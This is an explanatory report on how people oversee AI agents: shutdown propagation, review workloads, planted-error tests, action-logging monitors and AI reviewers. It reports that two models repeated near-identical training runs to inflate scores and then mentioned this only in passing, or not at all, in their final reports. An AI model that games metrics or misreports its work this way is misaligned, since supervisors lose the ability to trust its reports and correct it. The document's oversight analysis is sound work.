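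Restoring an earlier state solves only some of these problems. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs in detail. In 35 of them, restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the agent would have repeated the error because it came from the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. Nobody reran the tasks to check these judgements.

A restored agent can also repeat a payment it has already made. Payment software often recognises a repeated request by an identifying key, but an agent may write the request differently the second time, so the key may not match. Developers therefore have to design a safe stop for each kind of task. For example, the agent could finish or undo the current step and record its progress before it waits.

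The stop command must also reach every agent involved. Reid and colleagues warn that if someone shuts down an agent that has delegated work, the agents it started may keep running unnoticed. They recommend passing the shutdown on to those agents and setting time limits in case it doesn't reach them. At some mines, by comparison, one device could stop every truck within several hundred metres.

### Models that change and write their own reports

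A controller can still use years of experience with heavy trucks after a software update, because the trucks' weight and the effect of rain stay much the same. Experience with an AI model can go out of date faster. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that newer leading models appeared before the research group Epoch AI had finished writing up a test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

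A company therefore has to remeasure how often its agents need help whenever it changes models. If failures are rare, the measurement requires many tasks. Even if an agent completes 300 representative tasks without a serious failure, the company can be only about 95% confident that its true rate of serious failures is below 1%.

Agents also write many of the reports their supervisors read. Owen and Bye gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a better training method. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's report did not mention its own repeats.

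If scores vary at random around a method's true level, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above that level. A supervisor who reads only the report would mistake this luck for progress. The researchers found the problem in the transcripts, which showed that both models had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores.

In mines, reviewers can replay data that a truck's systems recorded automatically. Agents need a similar record that is made by separate software and that they cannot edit. Hossain and colleagues' monitor records the actions an agent takes, not the agent's description of them. Such a record takes more effort to read than a summary, but a supervisor can check a few of the agent's important claims against it.

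### Thirty reviews an hour

Suppose one person oversees ten agents that each need three reviews an hour. If a careful review takes four minutes, the agents create 120 minutes of review work every hour. Two people could finish it only by working without a pause, and a company would probably need three to keep the agents from waiting too long.

The company could instead leave one person in charge and cut each review to one minute. Reviews would then take 30 minutes of each hour, and the person would appear to have time to spare. The table assumes that two of the 30 requests contain a serious error, and that reviewers catch 80% of these errors in a four-minute review but only 30% in a one-minute review.

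| Each hour | Four-minute reviews | One-minute reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Completed reviews | 30 | 30 |
| Time spent reviewing | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Serious errors caught | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Serious errors approved | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Requests approved | 28.4 (95%) | 29.4 (98%) |

The number of completed reviews stays the same and the approval rate barely changes, but the reviewer would approve three and a half times as many errors, or about 11 in an eight-hour day instead of three. A manager who counts only approvals would see a cheaper system with no apparent loss of oversight.

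Review time would reveal the change. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay constant, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. But reviews can also get shorter because the display has improved, and a long review may only mean that the reviewer left the window open. Review time can therefore indicate a problem but not how serious it is.

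The most direct measure is how many planted errors reviewers catch during their normal work. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing this with how many reviewers catch when they have enough time. In the invented example, 20 planted errors would probably be enough to reveal the damage, since reviewers would catch about 16 with four minutes each and about six with one minute each. Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% would take nearly 300 planted errors before the change and as many after it. At five a day, each set would take about 60 working days, by which time the company might have changed models.

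Planted errors also test only for problems someone thought of. An operator should therefore give experts plenty of time to recheck a random sample of approved actions. It should record how often agents ask for a person, how long they wait for one, and any change to the thresholds for asking.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use these records for workplace surveillance, and that people may work to improve a measure instead of reviewing well. A company would probably get more reliable data if it used catch rates to set safe workloads and not to punish individuals.

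Nobody has established a general limit on the number of agents per person. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to find out how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. A company could estimate its own limit by adding agents gradually until reviewers start to miss more planted errors.

### Whether AI reviewers will replace people

Better models and AI reviewers may make most of this human work unnecessary. According to Hyrax, the automatic check in Anthropic's test with planted dangerous commands caught far more of them than the human testers did, and it did not get worse during the session. Anthropic says its automatic mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of violations, and using it to block actions reduced harmful outcomes from 43.3% to 5.0% for one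 agent.

People also cannot keep up with the volume of agents' actions. If a company's agents took ten million actions a day, spending ten seconds checking each one would require almost 3,500 people working eight hours without a break. Industrial experience supports automating such checks too, since ports needed fewer people per crane once the cranes could land containers themselves.

The AI reviewer in Anthropic's test missed 11% of dangerous actions. If one in 10,000 of the company's 10 million daily actions is dangerous, its agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions a day, and a reviewer with that miss rate lets through 110. The company still needs permissions that limit the damage, backups, and people who investigate what went wrong. A second AI reviewer would catch fewer of the 110 than its own test score suggests if it tends to miss the same actions as the first.

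Mitchell and colleagues warn that relying on better training could also make errors harder to notice. Developers often train models on what people approve. If tired people approve reports because they are fluent and easy to skim, training may produce more such reports. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not show that it has weakened oversight of agents.

People also still have plenty to correct in current models' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This result is weak evidence about how much correction future models will need, since models are improving quickly. It is also weak evidence that human approval prompts help, because a reviewer can miss most of a model's mistakes even when its work needs correcting.

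The case for replacing people is therefore strongest for routine approvals, where AI reviewers already catch far more than people do. It is weaker for decisions about what an agent may do, what its user meant, and whether the AI reviewer still works after an update. Those decisions are like those of the builder who opens a road to driverless trucks, who must still judge whether the road should be open even when the driving software improves.

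Companies that hand routine approvals to AI also need to keep some people able to take over. Reid and colleagues suggest reserving a proportion of decisions for people to maintain their skills. Reserving 2% of the 240 daily reviews in the earlier example would give people about five decisions a day, which would take 20 minutes at four minutes each. Nobody has tested whether that is enough practice.
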